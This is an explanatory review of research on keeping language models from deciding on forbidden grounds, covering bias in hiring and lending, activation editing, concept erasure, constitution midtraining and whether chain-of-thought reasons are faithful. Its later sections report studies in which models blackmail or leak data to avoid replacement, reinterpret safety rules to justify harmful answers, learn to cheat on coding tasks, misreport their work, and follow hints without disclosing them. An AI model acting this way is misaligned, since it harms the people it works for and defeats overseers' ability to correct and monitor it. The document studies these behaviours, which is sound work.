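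Input gradients suit images better than prose. A pixel can become slightly brighter, and an annotator can outline the part of a picture that should not matter. A language model converts each word into a list of numbers, but a small change to those numbers usually corresponds to no word at all. An annotator also can't outline an applicant's dialect, because it runs through the same sentences that describe her payments. Input gradients do work on text when the question is about single words. Ross and colleagues applied them to newsgroup posts, using a model that took word counts as input, and found that "church" counted towards Christianity.

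### Telling a model to disregard a fact

The simplest remedy for a general-purpose language model is an instruction. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, tested one on five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o. They converted 60 American CVs into a standard Japanese format and submitted each under 12 male and 12 female first names. The models rated candidates from 1 to 10.

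The same CV scored 0.162 points higher on average with a female name. The researchers told the models, in Japanese, to "completely disregard the candidate's name and gender" and not to infer gender from the name. The advantage fell to 0.137 points, a reduction too small to distinguish from chance. All five models favoured female names under the instruction, including Llama 3.3, which had shown no clear preference without it.

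Replacing the name with a placeholder removed almost the whole effect, which was inevitable because the name was the only difference between the two versions of each CV. Real CVs contain other clues, and *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) notes that removing names and pronouns may still leave words that reveal gender. The placeholder also led GPT-4o to refuse 42% of the requests that contained it. Hoffstedde and colleagues tried only one wording of the instruction, so another might work better.

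Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tried several wordings and compared the results with a stricter standard. They gave two models 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, and varied the person's race and gender. For the standard, they submitted each case without either fact, which showed what the model would have decided if it really had not known them.

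The table shows how far the answers were from these blind answers on average, measured as the change in the log odds of "yes". A distance of 1.34 could turn a 50% chance of approval into 79%.

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

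Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones, though most also reduced the differences between groups. Both can happen because an instruction may shift the answers for every group in the same direction. Qwen, for example, became more likely to say yes when told to ignore race and gender. A lender that compared only approval rates between groups would miss this shift, even though the mention of race would still be affecting its decisions.

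The same happened with a user's wish for agreement. GPT-4.1 tended to favour the user when it had to take sides in a dispute, but it favoured the other party when told not to be sycophantic.

Christian and Mazor's remedy is to let the model send a redacted version of the case to a fresh copy of itself. When the researchers supplied the copy's answer, both models usually adopted it, and the differences between races and genders were no longer significant. The models did worse when they had to manage the process themselves. Even when told to ignore race and gender, they consulted a copy in at most 30% of cases, and a third of GPT-4.1's redacted versions still contained gendered pronouns.

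Newer models may need less correction. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared fourteen models on pairs of job applications. OpenAI's models favoured White applicants by 2.12 percentage points in 2023 and Black applicants by 0.61 points in 2024, and showed no racial gap in 2026. But a model that passes one test of this kind can still fail another.

### Realistic details bring the bias back

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) began with short hiring prompts like those in earlier research. Each prompt included one of four instructions against bias, and the differences between groups were close to zero. They then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or a request to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

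With these details, the gaps between groups rose to as much as 12 percentage points, even though the instructions were the same. Every model that showed a gap favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. In Mistral Small, an open model, the racial gap grew from 2 points to 11. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the passages about diversity in Meta's description of its culture were the cause, but removing them made little difference.

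The practical argument for changing a model internally is that an employer can't test every combination of company, job and instruction, and an edit might work whatever the prompt contains. Equal outputs also don't prove that a model no longer represents race. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) found that Google's Gemma-3 12B treated mortgage applicants with Black and White names alike, but that strengthening its internal signal for race could reverse almost all of its decisions.

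### Removing an activation direction

At each layer, or stage of calculation, a language model represents every word or part of a word as a list of numbers called activations. Karvonen and Marks edited these in four steps:

1. They ran the model on artificial cases that varied the person's race or gender, and averaged the activations for each group.
2. They subtracted one group's average from the other's. They divided each number in the result by its usual spread, so that highly variable numbers would not dominate, then scaled the whole list to length 1. This gave the activation direction *u*.
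3. They measured how far each group's average lies along *u* and took the midpoint, *b*.
4. When the model processed a real CV, they moved every activation list *v* along *u* until it reached the midpoint.

The last step uses the formula

*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*) *u*

where *v* · *u* is the position of *v* along the direction. Suppose the lists had only two numbers, the group averages were (8, 6) and (0, 0), and the spreads were equal. The direction *u* is then (0.8, 0.6). The averages lie at 10 and 0 along it, so *b* is 5. A CV with one name produces (9, 3), which lies at 9. The edit moves it back by 4, to (5.8, 0.6). The same CV with another name produces (2.6, −1.8), which lies at 1, and the edit moves it forward by 4, also to (5.8, 0.6). The rest of the model then receives the same numbers for both.

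Real names also change the activations in other ways, so the edit does not make the two versions identical. But it reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every test, and usually to less than 1.

Editing also worked on a clue to race that remains when names are hidden. Karvonen and Marks took CVs without names and added membership of an alumni network, either at Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, or at Georgetown or Emory. The models favoured candidates from Howard or Morehouse. An edit based on names in the artificial cases greatly reduced this preference, which suggests that the models had been inferring race from the college.

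The edit did have drawbacks. The table shows the models' scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and the share of candidates they accepted when the prompt included realistic details.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
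| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to bias correction, but that can't easily explain the last row, where Gemma-3 12B's rate rose by 13.5 points. If half the candidates are Black and half White, closing a 12-point gap by raising the lower group's rate adds 6 points to the overall rate. Closing an equally large gender gap the same way would add about 6 more. That still falls short of 13.5, so the edit probably also changed how the model judged candidates in general. As with the instructions Christian and Mazor tested, the gap between groups can be small even when acceptance rates have changed a lot for everyone.

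The Gemma-3 models were also the reason for using the midpoint. Setting the position along *u* to zero is a simpler edit, but it severely damaged them.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) offers indirect support. It used a related edit to reduce dialect bias and found no evidence that the edit harmed general knowledge or mathematics ability. But its tests had only 500 and 200 questions, with sampling errors of more than 3 points, so a loss as large as Gemma-3 12B's would have been barely noticeable.

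Only someone with access to a model's internals can make such an edit. A lender that rents a closed model can redact the feature from the input and instruct the model to ignore it, but it has to rely on the developer to change the model itself.

### Allowing only permitted concepts

Removing forbidden grounds one at a time still lets a model use any other ground. Kenny and Shah (2024), in *Regulation of Language Models With Interpretability Will Likely Result In A Performance Trade-Off*, instead built a model that decides from a list of permitted grounds. The model read accounts of car accidents and judged whether the insured driver was liable, partly liable or not liable.

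An expert chose eight concepts, such as "the insured driver is liable" and "the other driver took no defensive action". People marked examples of each in 2,000 accounts. For each concept, the model averages its internal representations of the marked examples to make a prototype, then compares every sentence of a new account with that prototype. Only the best match for each concept counts towards the decision.

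The expert also decided whether each concept should count for or against each verdict. Training could change the size of each concept's weight but not its sign, so a closer match to "the insured driver is liable" could never reduce the score for liability.

This restriction lowered accuracy from 68.7% to 60.8% on the accident reports and from 84.2% to 77.4% on a public set of beer reviews. Similar models that could learn their own concepts did about as well as the unrestricted ones, so the loss came mainly from having to use the human list. Kenny and Shah used BERT, and the loss might differ in a current model.

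The list also restricts the model less than it appears to. One prototype, "The insured driver is liable", nearly restates the verdict, and a sentence might match it partly because it mentions the driver's nationality. The model picked the concept that people had marked as the best match only 46% of the time, though the human labellers often disagreed too. The lender could use narrower concepts, such as "missed two payments", but would still have to test what makes a sentence match each one.

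### Training on "reasons"

Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, use the word "reason" differently. They treat each neuron, a single number inside a network, as a piece of evidence for or against statements about the input. They run the network on a set of cases and list the neuron's activation in each, which gives its reasons vector. The neuron supports a statement to the extent that it is more active in the cases where the statement is true:

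strength = ½ · log(odds after ÷ odds before)

If all cases start out equally likely, the odds before are the number of cases where the statement is true divided by the number where it is false. The odds after are the same ratio with each case weighted by *e* to the power of the neuron's activation. Suppose two of four borrowers repaid, and a neuron has an activation of 1 for them and −1 for the others. The odds rise from 1 to *e*², about 7.4, so the neuron supports "this borrower repaid" with strength 1. A neuron with the same activation in every case has strength 0.

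Hornischer and Leitgeb trained a digit-recognition network with an extra loss term that rewards each output neuron for strongly supporting its own digit. The network stayed above 99% accuracy and became more accurate on pictures altered to cause mistakes. At one level of distortion, it got 44.6% right, compared with 27.1% for a network without the extra term.

In another experiment, they predicted people's incomes and penalised differences between the sexes in how strongly the output neuron supported a high prediction. With an income threshold of $50,000, the penalty improved one standard measure of fairness without reducing accuracy. With a threshold of $25,000, it improved only their own measure. The networks were small, and the researchers present the results as a first test of the method.

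The extra term for digits does not distinguish permitted grounds from forbidden ones. In the lender's past records, a neuron that tracks postcode activates identically to one that tracks repayment history, so both support repayment equally. The method would therefore accept a model that relies on postcode as having good reasons. Ross and colleagues' penalty can separate the two because a person specifies which input is irrelevant.

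### Removing too little or too much

That person also has to think of every substitute. Suppose the lender penalises postcode but adds the applicant's school, which matches postcode in every past record. The penalty reduces the weight on postcode to zero. If all the weights start at zero, training then gives history and school a weight of one half each. A southern applicant with a sound history is back at the cut-off, as before the penalty.

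An edit to a model's activations also covers only the attributes someone looked for. According to *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions* (2026), language models favour Black and female candidates but penalise disabled ones. An edit for race and gender might leave that penalty in place. Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025), in *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, found little overlap between the internal connections behind gender bias and those behind nationality bias. These connections also changed when they trained the models further on Shakespeare, so a developer may need to repeat an edit after each update.

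Even for the chosen attribute, making the group averages equal removes only what a linear predictor could use, meaning one that multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) points out that more complex predictors can still recover the attribute. For example, one number inside the lender's model might average 6 for group *a* and 4 for group *b* among people who repaid, and 4 and 6 among people who defaulted. If half of each group repaid, both groups average 5, so a linear method has nothing to remove. But a model that combines this number with a good prediction of repayment can partly tell the groups apart. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) therefore distinguishes methods that equalise the averages overall from one that equalises them separately for each outcome of the permitted task.

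Removing more information can destroy legitimate evidence. Suppose 80% of group *a* and 60% of group *b* have sound repayment histories, and the model stores a sound history as 1 and a poor one as 0. If the groups differ in nothing else, the direction between their averages is repayment history. Setting every applicant's value to the midpoint, 0.7, erases the difference between sound and poor histories. Karvonen and Marks reduced this risk by finding their directions in artificial cases where race and gender varied independently of the other facts. A lender that found directions using its own past records would not have that protection.

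*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) proposes a way to prevent any linear predictor from recovering the attribute while keeping the information needed for a task. Methods that also resist nonlinear predictors lose more useful information. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) designed one in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* and measured how much useful information was lost as it removed more of the attribute. The loss was smaller with representations from more capable models, which separate concepts better.

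Chandna and colleagues found a similar pattern when they disrupted the connections behind bias about nationality. In the smallest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, the disruption reduced one measure of bias by 36% but lowered its score on a grammar test by 23%. In the larger Llama-2, disrupting such connections reduced bias by 35% on one type of sentence with almost no loss on that test.

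Better separation between concepts does not help when the same concept has both a permitted and a forbidden use. For example, the lender's model needs dialect to interpret an applicant's letter but should not use it to judge her reliability. Removing dialect at every layer, as Karvonen and Marks did with race and gender, could make the model misread her statement that she had paid a debt and count the debt against her.

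## Does teaching a model the reasons behind its rules change what it acts on?

Developers can try to teach a model why a ground is forbidden instead of blocking that ground. Anthropic takes this approach in its constitution for Claude, and its announcement, *Claude's new constitution* (2026), emphasises it. The hope is that a model that has learned the reason for a rule will apply that reason in situations that no rule or example covers.

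The hypothetical lender's past records fit equally well with a model that uses repayment history and one that uses postcode. Suppose the lender first trained a language model on memos explaining that repayment history shows how people handle debt, while a postcode shows only where they live. Training it on the same records might then produce a model that uses repayment history. Researchers have tested this idea on other subjects, including cheese.

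### Learning the specification before the examples

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining. Developers then fine-tune it on examples of how an assistant should respond. Li and colleagues add a stage between these two, which they call model spec midtraining. They generate a large and varied set of documents that discuss what the specification requires and why, and train the model to predict this text, as in pretraining.

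In their simplest experiment, Li and colleagues used fine-tuning examples in which an assistant preferred some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. The assistant might have preferred cream cheese because it is cheap and easy to find, because it is American, or for no further reason. The researchers wrote one specification that based the preferences on affordability and another that based them on pro-American values. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, each on documents about one of the specifications, then fine-tuned both on the same cheese examples.

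The first copy later favored affordable options in art, transport and fashion, while the second gave more pro-American answers to questions about economics and culture. The cheese examples were identical for both copies, so they alone could not have caused the difference.

The documents might have caused it by themselves, though. Reading a lot of pro-American text could make a model pro-American whatever cheese it later learns to like. To show that the documents changed what the model learned from the examples, the two kinds of training must do more together than they do separately. Li and colleagues did find that the values were stronger in models that had received both. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, express the condition as a formula. Let *T*(*d*, *c*) be the strength of a value in a model, where *d* is 1 if the model trained on the documents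 and 0 if it didn't, and *c* is the same for the cheese examples. Then

interaction = [*T*(1, 1) − *T*(0, 1)] − [*T*(1, 0) − *T*(0, 0)]

Suppose a model gives pro-American answers 40% of the time with neither kind of training, 50% with the documents alone, 45% with the cheese examples alone and 70% with both. The documents add 10 points on their own and 25 points when the model also gets the cheese examples, so the interaction is 15 points.

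Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment with both values on six open models. The interaction was clearly positive in six of the twelve cases and barely positive in a seventh. In their Llama model, it was 16 points for pro-American values but indistinguishable from zero for affordability. They ran each condition only once and could not copy the original scoring exactly. Even so, the results suggest that documents can change what a model learns from ambiguous examples, but that they don't do so reliably.

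### An email agent that faces replacement

Li and colleagues also tested how midtraining affects more serious misconduct. In their fictional scenarios, a model works as a company's email agent and reads in the emails that the company may replace it. The model can prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking confidential data.

The specification for this experiment dealt with self-preservation. It explained how fear of shutdown can distort judgement and why a model with limited knowledge should be wary of thinking that the end justifies the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage the model to accept replacement calmly.

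The fine-tuning examples were short conversations in which the assistant followed this specification and wrote out its reasoning. None involved an email account or an opportunity for sabotage. In the comparison method, based on a technique called deliberative alignment, the model trained on the same examples without having read the documents.

| Training | Misconduct, Qwen2.5-32B | Misconduct, Qwen3-32B |
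|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor examples | 68% | 54% |
| Examples only | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then examples | 5% | 7% |

Baines and colleagues retested the released models and found similar rates for the full method, 3% and 11%, so this result is better supported than the one about cheese.

The documents also reduced the number of examples the models needed. With them, Qwen2.5 reached a comparable misconduct rate using about a fortieth as many examples. But when Li and colleagues gave Qwen3 up to 80,000 examples with written reasoning, it came close to zero misconduct even without the documents, so the test was too easy to show whether they still helped.

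### Explanations or more rules?

A longer specification might help because it explains the rules or just because it has more detail. To separate these possibilities, Li and colleagues wrote three specifications with the same five core rules. The first contained only the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third divided the rules into many subrules. The second and third were about the same length, and Li and colleagues used the same amount of training for all three.

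If the lender did this with its rule against using postcodes, the explained version might add that banks once refused to lend in certain neighbourhoods because of who lived there. The version with subrules might instead add bans on using an applicant's school or bank branch. A model that learned the explanation might work out for itself that using a bank branch can cause the same problem, while one that learned the subrules would already have a rule against using it but might miss a substitute for the postcode that the lender forgot to list.

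Adding either subrules or explanations reduced misconduct by the email agent. Both also reduced what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify a harmful act. In Qwen2.5, the misuse rate was 20% with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. In Qwen3, it was 6%, 2% and 0%. The advantage of explanations over subrules can't be due to length. But subrules also helped, so some of the improvement over bare rules probably came from having more guidance of any kind.

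### Good conduct with and without ethical reasoning

Anthropic had seen similar misconduct in its own Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to correct this. The researchers started with Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved 22% of the time on average across scenarios about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

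The researchers first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did nothing wrong. Misconduct fell only to 15%, even though the transcripts closely resembled the test.

The researchers then generated new transcripts with an added instruction, which they deleted before training. The most effective instruction was to be transparent, respect established rules and admit uncertainty. With this instruction, the assistant still did nothing wrong, but it was more likely to discuss its values and obligations instead of ignoring the chance to misbehave. Training on these transcripts reduced misconduct to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

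In the most efficient dataset, the user faced the dilemma instead of the assistant. Users asked for advice about situations where they could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the assistant gave a thoughtful answer in line with Anthropic's constitution. Training on 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of this advice worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. The resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. Since the advice was so unlike the test, the model can't have improved just by memorising what to do in the test scenarios.

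Most of the benefit depended on having Claude rewrite its draft advice after comparing it with the relevant part of the constitution. When the researchers skipped this step, the misconduct rate was 19%, almost as high as before training.

Kutasov and colleagues use "reasoning" to mean the explanation the assistant gives to the user. They turned off Claude's separate chain of thought in all these datasets. The model therefore learned to state certain reasons, and its conduct improved, but the training did not directly control what led it to state them.

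In the transcripts with ethical reasoning, the assistant has also noticed that there is an ethical problem. In the others, where it just gets on with its task, it may not have. Training on the transcripts with ethical reasoning might therefore teach a model to recognise a dilemma, which could improve its conduct whichever principle it cites. Someone could test this with transcripts in which the assistant recognises the dilemma but behaves well for a poor reason, such as the risk of getting caught. If these worked as well as the transcripts with ethical reasoning, the particular reasons would matter less than they seem to.

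### A sentence that gives no reason

A much simpler experiment shows why such controls are important. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, fine-tuned a small model on 150 maths problems whose solutions ended with a boxed answer. They tested whether the model would also box its answers to other questions, such as what to buy someone as a gift. In some versions of the training data, they began every solution with the same sentence.

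| Sentence at the start of each solution | Boxed answers to questions outside maths |
|---|---|
| None | 10.3% |
| A statement that the assistant always boxes its final answer | 94.5% |
| "This is one question from a larger set of problems." | 62.5% |
| "I always put my full effort into every question" | 44.5% |

The content of the stated policy matters, but comparing it with no sentence at all exaggerates its effect, as the last two rows show. The policy raised the rate by 84 points, while a sentence that doesn't mention boxes raised it by 52. De la Fuente and Conmy can't explain this but suggest that the words "a larger set of problems" may encourage the model to treat any question as an exercise that needs a formatted answer, so the sentence may not be a neutral control. Other irrelevant sentences raised the rate to between 21.5% and 24.7%.

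The stated policy probably worked because the model wrote the sentence and then followed it. When the researchers inserted the sentence at the start of a model's answer, the model became more likely to use a box, so in this case the model acted on a stated reason. But the sentence only announces a policy without explaining why boxing answers is a good idea, so the experiment is a weak test of teaching a model *why*.

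De la Fuente and Conmy came closer to that with advice about animals. Every version of one answer recommended moving a harmless spider outdoors instead of killing it. One version argued that spiders may have experiences that matter morally, while another cited only practical benefits, such as less mess to clean up. Models trained on the moral arguments later expressed more concern for animals when answering new questions. However, the grader scored expressions of concern, which the moral versions had taught the models to produce. It did not measure whether the models' recommendations had changed.

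### Examples that contradict the lesson

Baines and colleagues built an artificial world to find out how firmly midtraining fixes a motivation. A model acts as a clerk who assigns crews to trading voyages. Under a charter, the clerk must choose, from the crews with enough skill, the one that has had the fewest voyages that year, with further rules for ties. The charter never mentions price, but a rival principle is to choose the cheapest crew.

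The researchers trained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air, a large open model, on documents about following the charter and another on documents about choosing low prices. They then fine-tuned each copy on 8,192 examples in which the correct crew under the charter was also the cheapest. When the two principles later conflicted, the copy trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and the copy trained on the price documents chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

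The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases that clearly favoured the opposite principle. The first copy followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the second chose the cheapest crew only 46% of the time. A lender's records could easily contain as much contrary evidence. If a few loan officers had openly decided by postcode, their cases might undo the effect of the lender's explanatory memos.

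The results for the email agent were less extreme. When 2% of the examples contradicted the specification, Qwen2.5's rate of misconduct rose from 6% to 31% with midtraining, compared with 65% without it. When 20% of the examples did, the midtrained model returned to its original rate of misconduct. Midtraining therefore gave some protection, but not much against a larger share of contradictory examples.

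Describing a rule was also less effective than demonstrating it. In another trial, the fine-tuning examples covered only five of the charter's seven clauses. GLM-4.5-Air complied with the other two 19% of the time without midtraining on the charter and 53% of the time with it. For a smaller model, the figures were 26% and 37%. Both gains shrank when the researchers removed worked examples of those two clauses from the midtraining documents, leaving only descriptions. An explanation may therefore not be enough in situations nobody can demonstrate.

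Later training can weaken a lesson without contradicting it. De la Fuente and Conmy took two of the models that Li and colleagues had released and trained them further on ordinary, harmless conversations. At worst, the model without midtraining lost 88% of its improvement in conduct, while the midtrained one lost 39%. They ran this comparison only once.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* compares a model trained on stories and articles about well-behaved AI systems with one trained on similar material about badly behaved systems. The documents included the systems' reasons. After further training in mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, the two models behaved about equally well in most conversational tests. When tested as agents, they behaved no differently on average from a model that had not trained on the documents. The documents did not explain the model's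 own specification, so the result does not directly contradict Li and colleagues.

In contrast, Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of training on documents about Claude's constitution lasted through reinforcement learning. But that reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. Whether a taught reason keeps its effect seems to depend heavily on what the later training rewards.

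### Arguing that the rule does not apply

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) studied the worst case, in which later training directly rewards a model for breaking its rules. They started with gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, and wrote three constitutions with the same five rules, including rules to avoid serious harm and never to game an evaluation. One constitution gave no reason for the rules. Another said the model should follow them because its constitution assigned them. The third derived the other rules from a commitment to American interests.

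The researchers trained the models on documents about these constitutions, then on examples, and finally with rewards for following the rules. When the researchers asked the models about their choices, the model with assigned rules cited its constitution and the model with the American justification cited benefits to America. The training had changed the reasons the models stated.

The researchers then trained the models, and the original gpt-oss-20b, with rewards for answering certain harmful requests. Halfway through, the models trained on a constitution gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests in a test, compared with 82% for the original model. By the end, the rates were about equal. The motivation for the rules made little difference to this result. A model trained without the rule against harm learned to give harmful answers almost as slowly, so that rule explains little of the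 early delay.

In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for cheating on coding tasks. The models with constitutions learned to cheat, and again the motivation made little difference. But they still cheated about half as often as the original model on short writing tasks, so some of their earlier training still affected behaviour that the researchers had not rewarded.

Training on a constitution did change how the models wrote about harmful requests. In 92% of their harmful answers, they first argued that their rules did not apply, often by interpreting "harm" narrowly. The original model, given the same later training, did this in 34% of its harmful answers and otherwise often gave no justification. Khursheed and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, which means arguing towards a conclusion one is already inclined to reach. The models had retained their rules, but the rules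 influenced their arguments more than their answers. The experiment does not establish whether the arguments helped produce the harmful answers or only accompanied them.

This seems to conflict with the finding that explanations almost eliminated policy misuse, but Li and colleagues did not go on to reward their models for breaking the rules. Explanations may help a model interpret a rule in a new situation without making it follow the rule when it is rewarded for breaking it. The explanations also differed. Khursheed and colleagues justified avoiding harm by saying that America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust. That is an indirect reason not to hurt people, and a better one might have been more effective. They also tested only one model and trained it only once on each constitution, so they could have missed a modest difference between the motivations.

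### Is the taught reason the operative one?

A comment on the essay *RL generalization is controlled by why the policy took an action* distinguishes two easily confused claims. The first is that the reasons a model writes on the way to an answer affect how its behaviour generalises. The second is that why the model produces its output, including those written reasons, affects how it generalises. The advice dataset is good evidence for the first claim but weaker evidence for the second, because the researchers changed the explanations in the training text and did not measure what caused the model to write them.

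Good behaviour in new situations does not prove that a model acts on a taught reason, because developers can get broad improvements by rewarding conduct as well as by explaining it. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) found that rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios improved behaviour across dozens of benchmarks, including in areas the training had not covered.

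The strongest evidence that a model can act on a principle it was taught comes from the voyages. Baines and colleagues varied the price of the crew that the charter favoured. After fine-tuning in which the charter and the lowest price always agreed, the model that had read about the charter kept choosing that crew even as it became more expensive. This counterfactual test suggests that price was not influencing the choice much. After fine-tuning that included the 2% of contrary examples, the model grew much less likely to choose the charter's crew as its price rose. Yet in conversation it discussed and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking the model about its principles would not have revealed the change.

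Kutasov and colleagues found another sign that a model's good conduct can depend on something other than a principle. Before the new training, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more in one of the sabotage scenarios when the AI in the story had a different name, although the name has no bearing on whether sabotage is wrong. The researchers suspect that under another name the model falls back on what it learned about AI characters in pretraining. Even after training on documents about the constitution, their models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what they think themselves.

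These experiments show that teaching a model the reasons behind its rules can improve its behaviour in situations unlike the training examples. But the model may not be acting on those reasons. It might instead have learned to recognise dilemmas, imitate a well-behaved character or follow the rules without regard to their purpose.

To tell whether a model is acting on a rule or on the reason for it, a developer needs a case where the reason no longer holds. Suppose the lender teaches its model to ignore postcodes because they reveal applicants' race, then gives it applications from a city where every postcode has the same racial mix. A model that acts on the reason might start using postcodes there, while one that has learned only the rule would keep ignoring them. The lender might well prefer the model that has learned only the rule, because the other could wrongly conclude that the reason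 no longer holds in some other city.

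## Do a model's stated reasons match the reasons it acted on?

A US lender that refuses credit may cite only reasons it actually considered. If a language model recommended the refusal, the lender would naturally look for those reasons in the model's chain of thought or in the explanation it gives with its answer. Researchers usually measure how often such stated reasons match what influenced a model by giving the model something that changes its answer and checking whether the model mentions it.

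### Planting a hint

Suppose the lender's model recommends refusing an application. A tester resubmits it with one extra line, "The branch manager hopes this one goes through." The model now recommends approval and cites the applicant's steady income. The income was the same both times, so it can't explain the change. The model acted on the extra line but left it out of its explanation.

Most published experiments do the same thing with multiple-choice questions:

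1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option.
3. If the model switches to that option, check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

The disclosure rate is the share of switched answers in which the model mentions the hint. It excludes answers that the hint did not change, since there was no influence to disclose.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of experiment in 2023. They added misleading features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and models followed these cues without mentioning them. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two models trained to reason at length before answering. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Young (2026) reviews both experiments in *Lie to Me* and notes that,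 in the second, the reasoning was longer when it omitted the hint. A long explanation is therefore not evidence that a model has disclosed all its reasons.

Young repeated the test on twelve models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and six types of hint. The hints included a user's suggestion, an answer in the question's metadata and information the model was not supposed to have. The hints changed 10,276 answers. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on how a model was trained than on its size.

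The disclosure rate also varied by type of hint. Across all the models, it was 53.9% for hints that appealed to the user's opinion and 35.5% for hints that appealed to consistency. The first figure is more worrying for a lender, because applicants' letters are full of hopes and opinions.

Young also searched for keywords that referred to the hints and found them in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. A keyword search is a crude measure, since a model can mention a hint in order to reject it. But the gap suggests that a lender who reads only the final explanation will miss much of what the chain of thought reveals.

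All these rates depend on what counts as disclosure. A model might write "the user suggests C" and then argue for C on other grounds, and readers could disagree about whether it has admitted the influence. When Young applied three classification methods to the same cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that rewording the instructions to an automated judge changed the rates for all models by similar amounts, so comparisons between models are more reliable than any single rate.

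### Hints that take some working out

A model can copy an answer from a hint without mentioning the hint. This is harder when the hint requires calculation, as in "the number of the correct option is the remainder when 7⁵ is divided by 4". Few models can work that out reliably without writing down the steps, and the steps show that the model used the hint.

*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested this idea on eleven models. It measured how often each model followed a hint without mentioning it, then subtracted how often the model chose the same option with no hint. For example, a model that chose the hinted option without mentioning the hint in 19% of runs, and chose that option in 2% of runs with no hint, would score 17 points. Subtracting this baseline accounts for chance, since a model's answers vary from run to run and some apparent switches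 aren't caused by the hint.

With simple hints, every model scored above zero, and the highest score was roughly ten times the lowest. With complex hints, most models rarely followed the hints silently. The clear exception was Qwen3.5-122B, which scored 17 points.

The experiment used only questions that a model could answer correctly without a hint. A model that doesn't know the answer may reasonably follow a hint, so without this filter the results would overstate how much hints influence models on questions they can answer. The filter roughly halved the rate at which Gemini 2.5 Flash followed hints.

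These results are encouraging for anyone who wants to detect an elaborate scheme, such as sabotage that takes several steps to plan, but less so for the lender. Reacting to a postcode takes no more calculation than copying an answer, so a model can do it without writing about it.

Some dishonest behaviour also needs no planning. *why do models task game*, a study mainly of DeepSeek v4 Pro, describes models that misreport their work. Their reasoning often contains no plan to deceive, and a typical example is "Let me summarize what I've done." The study leaves open whether the model intends to deceive or has a habit of writing favourable summaries. Either way, someone who looked only for a stated intention to mislead would miss these cases.

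### Contradictions without a planted hint

Planted hints are artificial, and a model might explain its answers more accurately when nobody is trying to mislead it. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning in answers to ordinary questions. They asked models to compare two things, then swapped the two and asked again in a separate conversation.

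For example, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model correctly answered "no" in 99% of runs, and in the example they give, it explained that India is in the northern hemisphere. When they asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, the correct answer was "yes", but the model said "no" in 63% of runs. This time it argued that "south of" isn't meaningful for places on different continents.

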